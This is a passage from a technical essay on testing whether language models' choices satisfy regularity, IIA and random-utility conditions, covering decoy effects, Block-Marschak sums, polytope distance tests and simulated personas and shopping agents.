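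Identical calls to Jev typically differ by about 0.1 nats, so a comparison of any two calls will show some shift even if the added option does nothing. To correct for this, they ran every list twice. If the observed shift is s, and the two repeats differ by n₂ for the list of two and by n₃ for the list of three, they calculated

y = s² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2.

On average, s² equals the square of the true shift plus the noise variances of the two lists. The squared difference between two repeats of a list is on average twice that list's noise variance, so subtracting half of each squared difference from s² leaves, on average, the square of the true shift. For example, a measured shift of 0.30 nats with repeat differences of 0.20 and 0.10 gives 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065, or a corrected shift of about 0.25 nats. A single text can give a negative value, but the errors cancel over many texts. The square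 root of the average corrected value is the *root-mean-square* (RMS) shift, which measures the typical size of a shift in either direction.

The table shows the five kinds of added option. The RMS column covers the two collections of requests. The average shift combines the two collections, with the added option placed last, and is positive when the shift favours the correct label. The last column covers only banking requests.

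| Added option | RMS shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Probability taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random label from the same collection | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

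All ten RMS shifts, one for each kind of option in each collection, were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Run-to-run noise for the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, so the effect of an unrelated topic was only slightly larger than the noise and would have been easy to miss without repeated runs.

### What the unrelated topic implies

When an added option takes 0.1% of the probability, the log-odds bound allows a shift of about 0.002 nats between two options that started level, and at most 0.02 nats if they started at 95% and 5%. Adding the unrelated news topic moved the log-odds by 0.20 nats or more, at least ten times the larger limit and a hundred times the smaller. On many texts, therefore, one of the original labels must have gained probability when the topic was added.

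This step is an inference, since Rajput and colleagues conclude only that Jev violates IIA and list a regularity test as future work. The inference could be wrong because 0.1% is an average over texts. If the news topic took 4% on one text in forty, always from a rival that started with 5%, and nothing on the rest, the average would still be about 0.1% and the RMS shift about 0.20 nats, with no violation of regularity. But the news topic would then have to take most of the probability of a plausible banking label on those few texts, which is hard to believe. The probabilities for each text would show whether regularity was violated.

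The violations mostly disappear in averages, so a study that reported only average choice shares would probably have missed them. The unrelated topic favoured the right label by only 0.05 nats on average, because upward shifts on some texts largely cancelled downward shifts on others. Accuracy also hardly changed, from 85.5% with two options to 85.3–86.1% with three.

The shifts were larger on longer lists. With unrelated options as padding, the RMS shift grew from 0.26 nats on a list of four to 0.68 on a list of 32 and 1.02 on a list of 255. On the longest list, the padding received 6.8% of the probability and the average shift was 0.31 nats against the right label. Padding with labels from the same collection produced a smaller RMS shift, 0.80 nats at 255 options.

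Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call had no such effect, changing the right label's average probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. Extra text in the call is therefore not enough to change Jev's odds, and the extra option has to be on the same list.

### The paraphrase and the similar labels

The paraphrase test had the opposite result: IIA clearly failed, but regularity held on average. Before the paraphrase was added, the right label had an average share of 65.6% and the wrong one 34.4%. Afterwards, the right label had 64.0%, the original wrong label 23.6% and the paraphrase 12.4%. Neither original label gained share, as regularity requires, but the wrong one lost far more than the right one.

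Calculated from these average shares, the log-odds of right to wrong rose by 0.35 nats. Regularity allows a rise of up to 0.45 nats when the added option takes 12.4%, so the paraphrase taking share mostly from the wrong label could explain the whole change. Individual texts may still have violated regularity, since averaging can hide violations.

Debreu's bus example suggests two simple predictions for this test. Under Luce's axiom, the paraphrase counts as an independent third option, so the right label's share would fall to about 49%. Tversky's elimination by aspects treats the paraphrase as a copy, so the right label would stay at 65.6% and the two wrong wordings would split the rest evenly. Jev's result for the right label was close to the second prediction, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wrong wordings' combined share. Rajput and colleagues call this partial substitution.

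The label similar to the wrong answer also produced a similarity effect, shifting the odds by 0.10 nats towards the right answer. An attraction effect would have shifted them the other way, and the confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.12 excludes such a shift. The label similar to the right answer had no detectable average effect, although a similarity effect should have lowered the odds of the right answer.

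The absence of attraction is weak evidence about decoys such as Huber's beers, where the decoy costs the same as another beer but tastes worse. Banking labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" are only similar, and neither is a worse version of the other. Simonson's explanation of attraction applies only when one option is plainly better than another. To test it, Rajput and colleagues would need options that are plainly worse than one label but not the other.

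### Scoring options separately or together

A language model can score each option in a list without reading the others, then divide each score by the total to get probabilities. It can also read the whole list before scoring any option.

When each option is scored separately, as in a softmax with fixed logits, adding an option changes only the total used to normalize the probabilities. The choice probabilities therefore satisfy IIA, and hence regularity, so an attraction effect is impossible.

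A system that scores each option separately can't detect duplicates, so a second copy of B takes probability from A as well, as in Debreu's bus example. A model that reads the whole list can split probability between two options that mean the same thing. But it can also respond to an option that should make no difference.

Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two smaller systems on the texts where Jev was uncertain. They report that one of these, Kev-4B, scores each option separately. For the other, they listed all the options in a prompt to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained model, and read the probability of each option's name.

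| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option (nats) | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Average shift, label similar to the wrong one | +0.10 | +0.004 | +0.18 |
| Average shift, paraphrase of the wrong one | +0.37 | +0.005 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding | 63% | 58% | 50% |

Kev-4B's odds barely changed, as expected if it scores each label separately. Adding the paraphrase lowered the right label's log-odds against the two wrong wordings combined by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.69 that Luce's axiom predicts for an exact copy. Kev-4B's accuracy also fell the most as the list grew, because each unrelated label took some of the probability.

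The prompted model shifted most, but its shifts are harder to interpret because its accuracy with two options is 55%, barely better than guessing. If a model hardly distinguishes the options by their content, other features of the prompt may influence its logits more. The prompted model's shifts are therefore a poor guide to stronger models that read options in the same way.

Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option gives a similar comparison within one model. With separate questions, adding any option or padding the set to as many as 128 options changed the ratio between the two original labels' "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats (RMS). But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. On this task, presenting the options together made Jev more accurate but also made its probabilities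 depend on the list.

### Two regularity conditions in JevBench

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tests 21 openly released models with the same interface as Jev. Each model reads a text and a question and returns probabilities for yes and no, for a list of options, or for the levels of a scale. The benchmark applies 50 consistency conditions to cases from twelve areas of work, such as customer support and recruiting, and the reported version has 24 tests for each condition.

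Two of the conditions that Feng considered are forms of regularity:

- After an addition, no original option may gain probability.
- After a removal, no remaining option may lose probability.

The benchmark scores neither of them because Feng left out conditions that follow from stronger ones, and both follow from IIA. It therefore has no pass rates for regularity itself, but the pass rates for the corresponding IIA tests set a lower limit on what those would be.

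When an option is added, the IIA test drops it from the results, rescales the other shares to total 100%, and compares them with the original shares. The violation is half the sum of the absolute differences, and a model passes if this is at most 5 percentage points. In the headphones example, A and B had 60% and 40% before C was added, and 45% and 52% afterwards. The later shares rescale to 46.4% and 53.6%, so the violation is 13.6 points, while B's unrescaled share rose by 12 points. The rise in any option's share cannot exceed the IIA violation, so every test that passes for IIA at the 5-point tolerance would also pass for regularity at the same tolerance.

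| Change to the list | Average pass rate for IIA | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an off-topic option | 86.9% | 25% | 100% |
| Remove one option | 72.4% | 45.8% | 100% |

The true pass rates for regularity could be much higher, especially for removals. For example, if the car has a 50% share and the red and blue buses have 25% each, removing the red bus might leave the car and the blue bus with 50% each. This result fails IIA by 17 points but satisfies regularity, because neither remaining option loses share. When the removed option had a large share, results can fail IIA by a wide margin without violating regularity.

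An IIA failure is more likely to violate regularity when the added option is off-topic. If the added option took less than 5% and the model failed the test by more than 5 points, at least one original option must have gained share. Feng doesn't publish the off-topic option's probability, but it was probably small in most cases. Many of the roughly 66 failures in 504 tests therefore probably violate regularity, although some of the gains may be smaller than 5 points.

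The tolerance also makes a pass weak evidence of stability. A shift of 0.20 nats from an even split changes the shares by just under 5 points. A model with shifts as large as those the unrelated topic caused in Jev could therefore pass most of the tests.

### Passing without reading the question

A model that ignores its input and gives every option the same probability passes all of these tests. With four options, each gets 25%. Adding a fifth lowers each original option to 20% and leaves their ratios unchanged. Removing one of the four raises the others to 33%.

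Feng included such a model for comparison. It scored 89.4 out of 100 over the whole benchmark, while the 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing. Regularity restricts how shares change, and a chooser with no preferences meets it as easily as one with perfectly stable preferences. This is another reason passing a regularity test doesn't confirm either random utilities or a persona mixture.

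Three of the real models passed every IIA test. One of them, CLM, scores each option separately and was 63.5% accurate. Another, Open-Jev-9B, was 88.4% accurate, close to the best in the benchmark. A model can therefore have stable odds and still answer accurately on these tests, even though asking separate yes/no questions lowered Jev's accuracy.

Kev-4B failed 9 of the 72 IIA tests, which include a third kind that offers pairs of options alone. A model that scored each option separately should have passed all 72. Feng describes Kev-4B as having a *pointer head*, an added component that assigns probability to the options themselves instead of to answer letters. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, or its score for each option may depend on the others more than Rajput and colleagues suggest.

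How a model gives its answer seems to affect how often it passes IIA tests. The four models with pointer heads passed between 85% and 90% of the tests, while the seven that put probability on answer letters passed between 64% and 81%. Of two versions of one Qwen model trained on the same data, the one with a pointer head passed 85% and the one that answered directly passed 76%.

### How closely decision models resemble chat models

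Of the 21 decision models in JevBench, 14 are adapted from text-generating Qwen or Gemma models, families that also include chat models. The seven that answer with letters are the most similar to a chat model that has to reply "A" or "B", since both read the whole list and then put probability on a letter. Feng did not test general chat models and calls doing so the natural next step.

A larger difference is that questions such as whether a customer asked for a refund have right answers. The probabilities therefore express the model's confidence that a label is correct rather than how much it likes the label. Developers also train decision models to match known answers, and often train them further to make their probabilities accurate. When an irrelevant label changes the odds, this shows that the model's confidence is unstable, but not that its preferences between headphones or job candidates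 are. The results do show that an irrelevant line on a list can shift the odds between two others, and chat models also read their options as a list.

The portfolio experiment is closer to the original question because its subjects were chat models and its options involved a real trade-off. Its main limitation is that the models answered with a single letter. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 nats in Llama 3.1 8B. They did not repeat this test with the third portfolio, so it is unknown whether reasoning makes the odds more or less sensitive to an irrelevant option.

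## Tests of the full random-utility model across many choice sets

Most of the experiments so far compare a short list with a longer one that contains it. *A Nonparametric Approach with Marginals for Modeling Consumer Choice* (2022) proves that if each choice set contains the one before it, some mixture of rankings can reproduce any choice shares that satisfy regularity, so regularity is the only condition to test on such data. When lists overlap in more complicated ways, further conditions can apply, and a language model's choices can satisfy regularity in every comparison and still violate them.

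### Block-Marschak sums

These further conditions use *Block-Marschak sums*. The sum for option x at a choice set S combines x's share from S with its share from every larger set that contains S. Shares from sets with an odd number of extra options count as negative:

K(x, S) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × P(x from T),

where T runs over S and every larger choice set that contains it, and |T| is the number of options in T.

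If a model draws rankings at random, K(x, S) is the probability that it draws a ranking in which x is the best option in S but every option outside S ranks above x. Saito (2019) proves this in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. The sums can't be negative because they are probabilities.

With three options, as the headphones example showed, this adds nothing to regularity. The sum for A at {A, B} is the share that A loses when C is added, which is never negative under regularity, and the sum for A at the full list is just A's share. The remaining kind of sum is for A on its own:

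1 − P(A from {A, B}) − P(A from {A, C}) + P(A from {A, B, C}).

With three options A, B and C, the Block-Marschak sum for A at {A} equals the sum for B at {A, B} plus the sum for C at {A, C}, so it can't be negative if regularity holds. *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility* (Li, 2021) likewise replaces the Block-Marschak condition with a form of regularity when people choose in two periods from three options each time.

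### Four options that satisfy regularity and still fail

Suppose a model chooses among four options, x, y, z and w. Every pair splits 50–50, and the longer lists give these shares:

| Choice set | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 40% | 40% | 20% | – |
| x, y, w | 40% | 40% | – | 20% |
| x, z, w | 33.3% | – | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| y, z, w | – | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| x, y, z, w | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

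No option ever gains share when the list grows, so regularity holds everywhere. But the sum for x at {x, y} is

0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

Adding z to the list of x and y lowers x's share by 10 points. Under a random-utility model, this means that x ranks above y but below z in 10% of runs. Adding w instead also lowers x's share by 10 points. Adding both can therefore lower it by at most 20 points, because x loses only the runs in which it ranks above y but below z or w. In the table, x's share falls by 30 points, which neither a fixed mixture of personas nor stable utilities with fixed noise could produce.

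Of the 32 sums in this example, two others are negative. The sums for x at {x, z} and at {x, w} are each about −0.03. A language model might produce this pattern if it compared the options carefully on lists of two and three but used a cruder rule on lists of four.

*The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model* (Berbeglia, 2018) reproduces a similar example, which McFadden and Richter devised and later authors adapted for a shopper who may buy nothing. The shopper buys nothing 50% of the time when one product is on offer, 40% with two and 25% with three. Each product's share also falls as the list grows, from 50% to 30% to 25%, so regularity holds. But if one product is already on offer, adding either of the others lowers the chance of buying nothing by 10 points, while adding both lowers it by 25. The sum for buying nothing is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05. If a language model sometimes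 declines to choose, its refusal rates could fail the test in the same way.

These violations take more data to detect. By the same kind of sample-size formula as before, a researcher who tests only the sum of −0.1 needs about 550 answers from each of four lists, or 2,200 in total. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 600 in total.

### Why non-negative sums are enough

Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978. If a researcher has the shares for every possible choice set and no sum is negative, some mixture of rankings reproduces those shares exactly. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits the full result to a series of papers from 1960 to 2004. The last, by Samuel Fiorini, treats the sums as flows through a network.

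A ranking can be built from the top by striking the best option off the full list, then the best of those left, until the list is empty. K(x, S) is the fraction of runs in which this process reaches the list S and then strikes off x. The fraction of runs that reach a list must equal the fraction that leave it. If no K(x, S) is negative, an analyst can trace routes from the full list to the empty one. Each route is a ranking, and its probability is the fraction of runs that follow it.

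In the four-option example, the sums for z at {x, y, z} and for w at {x, y, w} are both zero, so no run reaches the list of x and y. Yet the shares imply that y is struck off that list in 10% of runs and x in −10% of runs.

With four or more options, different mixtures of personas can give the same shares, so passing the test would not identify which personas a model contained. As with regularity, giving each persona its own noise doesn't explain a failure, because *Irrational Random Utility Models* also shows that the sum for a mixture is the weighted average of its components' sums.

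### Lists that nobody offered

Few experiments offer every possible choice set. When some are missing, regularity may be impossible to test even though the shares rule out every mixture of rankings. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. Regularity does not restrict shares from pairs alone. But any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so the three shares can add up to at most 200% in a mixture, and here they add up to 240%.

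This is a simple case of the *Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference*, which McFadden and Richter introduced and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) proves in one paragraph. Under the axiom, the shares of any collection of choices can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce.

Choice shares that look inconsistent can still fit a random-utility model. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. If everyone had the same utilities, and larger differences in utility made choices more consistent, people should choose KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. But a mixture of four rankings reproduces all three shares. In 58% of cases the ranking is KitKat, then M&M's, then fruit snacks,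 and in most of the rest fruit snacks come first.

### Measuring the distance from every mixture

A researcher can test all the conditions at once by treating the shares as a point in space. In the headphones example, the shares are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B in the two-item list, and 0.45 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.03 for C in the three-item list, which gives the point (0.60, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.03). A single ranking gives a point whose coordinates are all zeros and ones. For instance, the ranking CBA puts B first in the two-item list and C first in the three-item list, which gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

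A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of such points. All the possible averages form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the points for single rankings. The shares fit some mixture if and only if their point is inside the polytope or on its surface.

If the point is outside the polytope, the researcher finds the nearest point in it. For the headphones, that point gives B a 45.1% share on both lists. The distance between the two points is 0.111, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the five pairs of shares.

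Sampling error can put the observed shares outside the polytope even if the true shares belong to it, so she also needs a p-value. The usual method, the *bootstrap*, draws new samples from the recorded answers and recalculates the distance each time. Si explains that it fails here because the polytope has edges and corners. If B's true share is 40% on both lists, the true shares lie on a face. B then seems to gain in about half of samples, which makes the distance positive, and the distance is zero in the rest. Small errors in the starting shares can therefore change how the resampled distances behave.

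Si avoids this with the *numerical delta method*, as do Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. For each new sample, let e be the difference between the resampled and observed shares. In the version that Chang and colleagues use, the researcher multiplies e by m = n^(1/6), where n is the sample size, and adds the result to the observed shares p. The p-value is the fraction of samples in which

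d(p + m × e) − d(p) ≥ m × d(p),

where d is the distance to the polytope. The magnified errors are larger than ordinary sampling error, so the calculation takes in the shape of the polytope around the observed shares. They still shrink as the sample grows, because e shrinks faster than m rises.

### Why the test is hard to compute

The number of corners grows very quickly with the number of options:

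| Options | Rankings | Block-Marschak sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 5,120 |
| 13 | 6.2 billion | 53,248 |
| 18 | 6.4 quadrillion | 2.4 million |

With 13 options, storing the choices that every ranking implies for pairs alone takes about 61 gigabytes. A program can avoid listing all the rankings by adding useful ones gradually, but finding the next useful ranking is also a hard problem. Chang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a set of shares belongs to the polytope is *NP-hard*, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The bootstrap adds more computation because it requires a separate distance for each of its thousands of samples.

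Chang and colleagues work with the Block-Marschak sums instead of the rankings, which are far more numerous. Where a choice set is missing from the data, their program treats its shares as unknowns and looks for values that make every sum non-negative. The sums also have a repetitive structure that suits graphics processors. On data from people choosing among 25 options, a related method they developed cut computing time from 57 hours to 25 minutes.

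### Eighteen Apple Watches

Chang and colleagues then applied the test to two recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, chosen because both are fairly capable and cheap to run. The options were 18 Apple Watches. One printed example includes a 46 mm watch in black aluminium for $329 and a 42 mm watch in rose gold for $299. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was spending its own money and was not an assistant or adviser. The model had to pick exactly one watch and reply with only that watch's number.

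The 8,807 choice sets included all 153 pairs, all 816 sets of three, and a random 3% of the sets of each larger size. Chang and colleagues asked each model about every set 2,000 times, or 17.6 million times per model, and shuffled the watches each time.

The last column of the table converts each distance into the number of percentage points of share that would have to move from one watch to another, in every choice set, to cover that distance.

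| Model | Distance | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Equivalent shift per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 | 5.4 points |

The test rejects the hypothesis that either model's choices come from a fixed mixture of rankings, and therefore also rejects stable utilities with fixed noise. Each p-value comes from 10,000 bootstrap samples, so 0.000 means that fewer than five of them met the condition. The departures are not tiny, although with so many answers even a tiny one could be statistically significant. Sampling error could account for only a distance of less than 2 for either model.

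The same test did not reject the random-utility model for people choosing among 25 options (p = 0.139). Their choices were a distance of 2.299 from the model over 301 choice sets, equivalent to a shift of 9.4 points per set, which is almost as large as GPT-6 Luna's. Sampling error alone could plausibly have produced the human figure, so it does not show that people are as inconsistent as GPT-6 Luna.

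DeepSeek V4 Flash is closer to the polytope than GPT-6 Luna, and the difference is significant at the 10% level by a cautious calculation. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a smaller departure from rational choice, but some of the gap may reflect how random the models' choices are rather than how stable their preferences are. A model that picks watches entirely at random has a distance of zero, just as a model that ignores the question passes Feng's tests. Picking at random in half of its runs would at least halve a model's distance. GPT-6 Luna's confidence interval is narrower although both models gave the same number of answers, which indicates that its answers varied less.

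Position bias could also have contributed to both rejections, because shuffling doesn't always remove it, as the example from Yin and colleagues showed. Chang and colleagues don't report results for each order separately.

### Regularity or the higher-order conditions?

The published results can't show whether either model violated regularity, because Chang and colleagues report only one distance for each model. A large distance could come from decoys that raise another watch's share, which would violate regularity, from added options that together reduce a watch's share by more than the sum of their separate reductions, or from both.

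The collected answers would be enough to test whether adding a third watch to a pair raises the share of either original watch. Each list of three contains three pairs, and each pair allows two comparisons, which gives six comparisons per list and 4,896 over all the lists of three. With 2,000 answers per list, the standard error of each comparison is at most 1.6 points, so a rise of about seven points would be significant even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

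The 3% sample should also contain about 92 lists of four. Every pair and every list of three was offered, so each list of four forms a complete four-option experiment with 12 sums like the one for x at {x, y}. If some of those sums were clearly negative in lists where no watch ever gained share, the higher-order conditions would have failed even though regularity held.

A researcher could reduce the influence of position by limiting the regularity comparisons to runs in which the third watch came last. She would then compare about 1,000 answers from each order of the pair with about 333 from the list of three.

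## Choices by assigned personas and simulated agents

The proof that a persona mixture obeys regularity assumes that the same personas choose from both lists in the same proportions. When a model draws its own personas, a researcher can't check this, so defenders of the hypothesis can always argue that the added option changed which personas answered. Assigning the personas largely rules out this explanation. Suppose that, for both lists of headphones, the researcher begins 60 of every 100 prompts with a description of a thrifty student and the other 40 with a description of a hi-fi enthusiast. If B's pooled share rises when she adds C, the reason can't be that more enthusiasts answered, because she fixed their number.

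The pooled share can rise only if at least one persona's own choices violate regularity, because the change in the pooled share is a weighted average of the changes within each persona. If the pooled share rises from 40% to 52%, at least one persona's share must have risen by 12 points or more. The starting shares can show which persona violated regularity. Suppose the enthusiast has a weight of 40% and the student 60%. If the enthusiast already chose B 85% of the time, that share can rise by at most 15 points, which adds at most 6 points to the pooled share. The student's share must then have risen by at least 10 points to account for the other 6.

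Pooling answers across personas can hide a regularity violation by one of them, because adding an option may raise another option's share for that persona but not in the pooled data. Averaging over prompts can hide a violation in one prompt in the same way. With enough answers from each persona, it is better to test each one separately.

The main hiring experiment by Valkanova and Yordanov fits the simplest form of this design, since they assigned the same role, a fair and experienced recruiter, in prompts with and without the decoy.

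### What a description leaves open

The argument works only if the assigned description fixes which persona the model simulates. "A thrifty student" could be someone who always buys the cheapest pair or someone who saves up for a pair that will last. The model might simulate either one on a given run, and the researcher controls only how many prompts describe a thrifty student. If adding C makes the model simulate the second student more often, B's share rises even though neither student's preferences have changed.

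Some evidence suggests that descriptions constrain answers tightly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on the attributes of one real person in the European Social Survey. Their answers to 15 attitude questions correlated at 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) or 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer of people with the same attributes. The real people's answers correlated with those averages at only 0.44. The synthetic respondents answered as if applying a simple rule to a few cues in the description. That would make them poor copies of individuals, but it roughly satisfies the assumption behind the fixed-persona argument.

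In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), switching to a multiple-choice answer format significantly influenced 55% of the models' decisions, slightly more than changing the persona did. A persona that answers differently when the format changes may also answer differently when options are added. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models followed their assigned personas inconsistently, especially when the personas had uncommon preferences.

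Adding detail to a persona's description doesn't necessarily help, and it can change the persona. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated American voters and varied how much of their descriptions a language model wrote. The more the model wrote, the further left the voters moved, until the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulation. The researcher therefore needs to use exactly the same description with both lists. She can also ask several unrelated questions in the same conversation to check whether the answers seem to come from the same person.

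### Attraction and compromise in 501 digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people with their *digital twins*, language models prompted to answer as a particular person. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters in all. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and 48 of them came from experiments on heuristics and biases. All the twins used the same model and differed only in their prompts.

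In one of the 19 studies, 501 people and their 501 twins each made three imaginary purchases. They chose once from two options, once from three options that included a decoy dominated by the target, and once from three options that included an extreme one, which made the target the middle option. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described by price and quality. Peng and colleagues wrote new options for the study, so these couldn't have been in the model's training data.

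The table shows their estimates. A positive number means the target's share of all answers was higher with three options than with two, which would violate regularity. They coded the two kinds of list as +1 and −1, so the change in the log-odds of choosing the target rather than anything else is about twice the number shown.

| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | +0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
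| Compromise | +0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed an attraction effect. A change of 0.36 in the log-odds would raise the target's share from 50% to about 59%. They showed no compromise effect overall, although the more attentive people, judged by how long they took to answer, did. The twins' absolute share didn't rise in either case and clearly fell in the compromise trials.

That fall is compatible with regularity if the extreme option took all the choices that the target lost. If it took fewer, the competitor's share must have risen, which violates regularity. The estimates cover only the target, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

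The twins' results are weak evidence that decoys don't affect them, because the twins chose the target so often that a decoy could hardly raise its share. Across all the trials, a twin's odds of choosing the target were about 17 times a person's. If a person had an even chance of choosing it, a twin would choose it about 94% of the time, so a decoy could add at most 6 percentage points. A fairer test would first adjust the prices until the twins split evenly between the two original options.

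The same 501 twins chose from both shorter and longer lists, so the overall mix of personas was fixed. But Peng and colleagues assigned products to trials at random, so a twin could choose between two printers and then among three televisions. The shorter and longer lists for any one product therefore went partly to different twins. Random assignment makes those groups similar on average, which is enough for a pooled test, but one choice per list can't show whether a particular twin violates regularity.

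The 501 prompts also probably did not produce 501 different choosers, so the pooled result may be closer to one model answering 501 times with small variations than to a population. Twins matched their own person's choice 58% of the time for pairs, 59% with the decoy and 55% with the extreme option. A model that always chose the target would match every person who also chose it, so scores like these require little knowledge of the individual. Across all 19 studies, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. Prompts with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and prompts with no personal information scored 0.734. Full descriptions captured differences between people better, but the average correlation between twins and people was still only 0.20, compared with 0.08 for prompts with no personal information.

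### A third road that almost nobody takes

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, simulated commuters chose the target road more often when a decoy was available. The commuters all have the same persona and earn 25,000 Hong Kong dollars a month. They can take Road 1, which is free, or Road 2, which is faster but costs 30 dollars. A second version adds Road 3, which costs 34 dollars. When the roads are empty, Road 2 takes 30 minutes and Road 3 takes 37, so Road 2 dominates Road 3. Road 1 doesn't dominate Road 3, because it is cheaper but slower. Road 3 is therefore a standard attraction decoy for Road 2.

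| Setting | Empty Road 1 takes | Roads 1 / 2, without Road 3 | Roads 1 / 2 / 3, with Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 minutes | 31% / 69% | 24% / 74% / 2% |
| C | 40 minutes | 45% / 55% | 32% / 66% / 1% |

Adding Road 3 raises Road 2's absolute share by 5 points in Setting A and 11 in Setting C. A conventional traffic model, calibrated to match the two-road shares, predicts that nobody takes Road 3 and that Road 2 stays at 69% in A and 55% in C. In Setting B, Road 2 has half the capacity and becomes congested, so Road 3 is a serious alternative rather than a decoy. Road 3 takes 49% of the traffic there, close to the 53% that the conventional model predicts.

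Settings A and C would both violate regularity if these were shares of isolated choices, but the simulation produces the shares differently. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.1, represents all the commuters, and it never picks a road. Each simulated day, it receives the travel times and tolls and names the roads to use more often. A fixed rule then moves probability towards those roads by multiplying the share of each road the agent did not name by 2/3 on the first day, 3/4 on the second, 4/5 on the third, and so on.

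The steps are therefore largest at the start. In one published example from Setting C, the shares after the first update were 26.7%, 56.7% and 16.7%. Reversing the update rule gives a starting guess of 40%, 35% and 25%, so naming Road 2 once raised its share by about 22 points. The agent made that starting guess itself, after reading which roads existed. A final share of 66% results from the starting guess and the updates that follow, so it is not a choice share, which is the fraction of independent runs in which the model picks an option.

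### How congestion complicates the comparison

A test of regularity assumes that the options shared by two lists are identical, but in the simulation each road's travel time depends on its traffic. By the published formula, Road 2 in Setting C takes 31.0 minutes when 55% of commuters use it and 32.1 minutes when 66% do, while Road 1's time falls from 40.6 to 40.2 minutes. By the end, the travel times the agent was comparing differed slightly between the two versions.

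These differences should have made Road 2 less attractive, so the final congestion can't explain its gain. Early congestion might explain some of it, because if the agent starts by sending a quarter of the commuters down Road 3, the other two roads are emptier during the first days. Later updates dilute the adjustments made on those days, but the agent rereads its earlier experiences and judgements every day, so an early advantage could still affect its later answers. In an isolated choice, the travel times would be the same on both lists and no earlier answer could influence the choice.

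The published shares also make the results look more consistent than they were. Each setting had ten runs, and the shares are averages of the six closest to the overall mean, which gives a stable summary but leaves out some of the variation.

The prompt might also have contributed. In pilot trials, the agent sometimes worked out what a minute was worth and chose the road with the lowest total cost, a method that would make Road 3 irrelevant. The researchers therefore told it to behave like a human with bounded rationality and to rely partly on intuition. The instruction doesn't mention decoys, but it discourages the kind of reasoning they are least likely to affect.

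The agent's written reasoning does suggest an attraction effect. The agent often compared the two toll roads first, noted that Road 3 was slower and more expensive, and then favoured Road 2. This resembles Simonson's proposal that people have a reason to choose the target when it is clearly better than the decoy. A follow-up could hold the travel times constant and ask the agent to choose one road in each new conversation, with and without Road 3. If Road 2's share still rose from 55% to 66%, neither congestion nor the updating rule could be responsible.

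### Agents that shop from longer lists

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI assistants search for businesses, contact them and accept offers for their users. Users were generally worse off when the search returned more businesses. In one comparison, their welfare fell by 65.4% with Sonnet-4 and by 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned, and assistants tended to accept early offers.

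Welfare can fall without a violation of regularity. Suppose an assistant chooses the best of three restaurants 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Three worse restaurants are then added and take 45% of the choices, leaving the original three with 40%, 8% and 7%. The user does worse on average, but no original restaurant's share has risen, so regularity holds. Testing regularity would require each original business's share of choices before and after the search results grew.

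Some simulated markets can't provide evidence about how added options affect choices, because their designers set that effect in advance. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, the buyer is a formula that weighs quality against price and adds 0.4 to the target's utility whenever a decoy is present, so any attraction effect in the results comes from that bonus.

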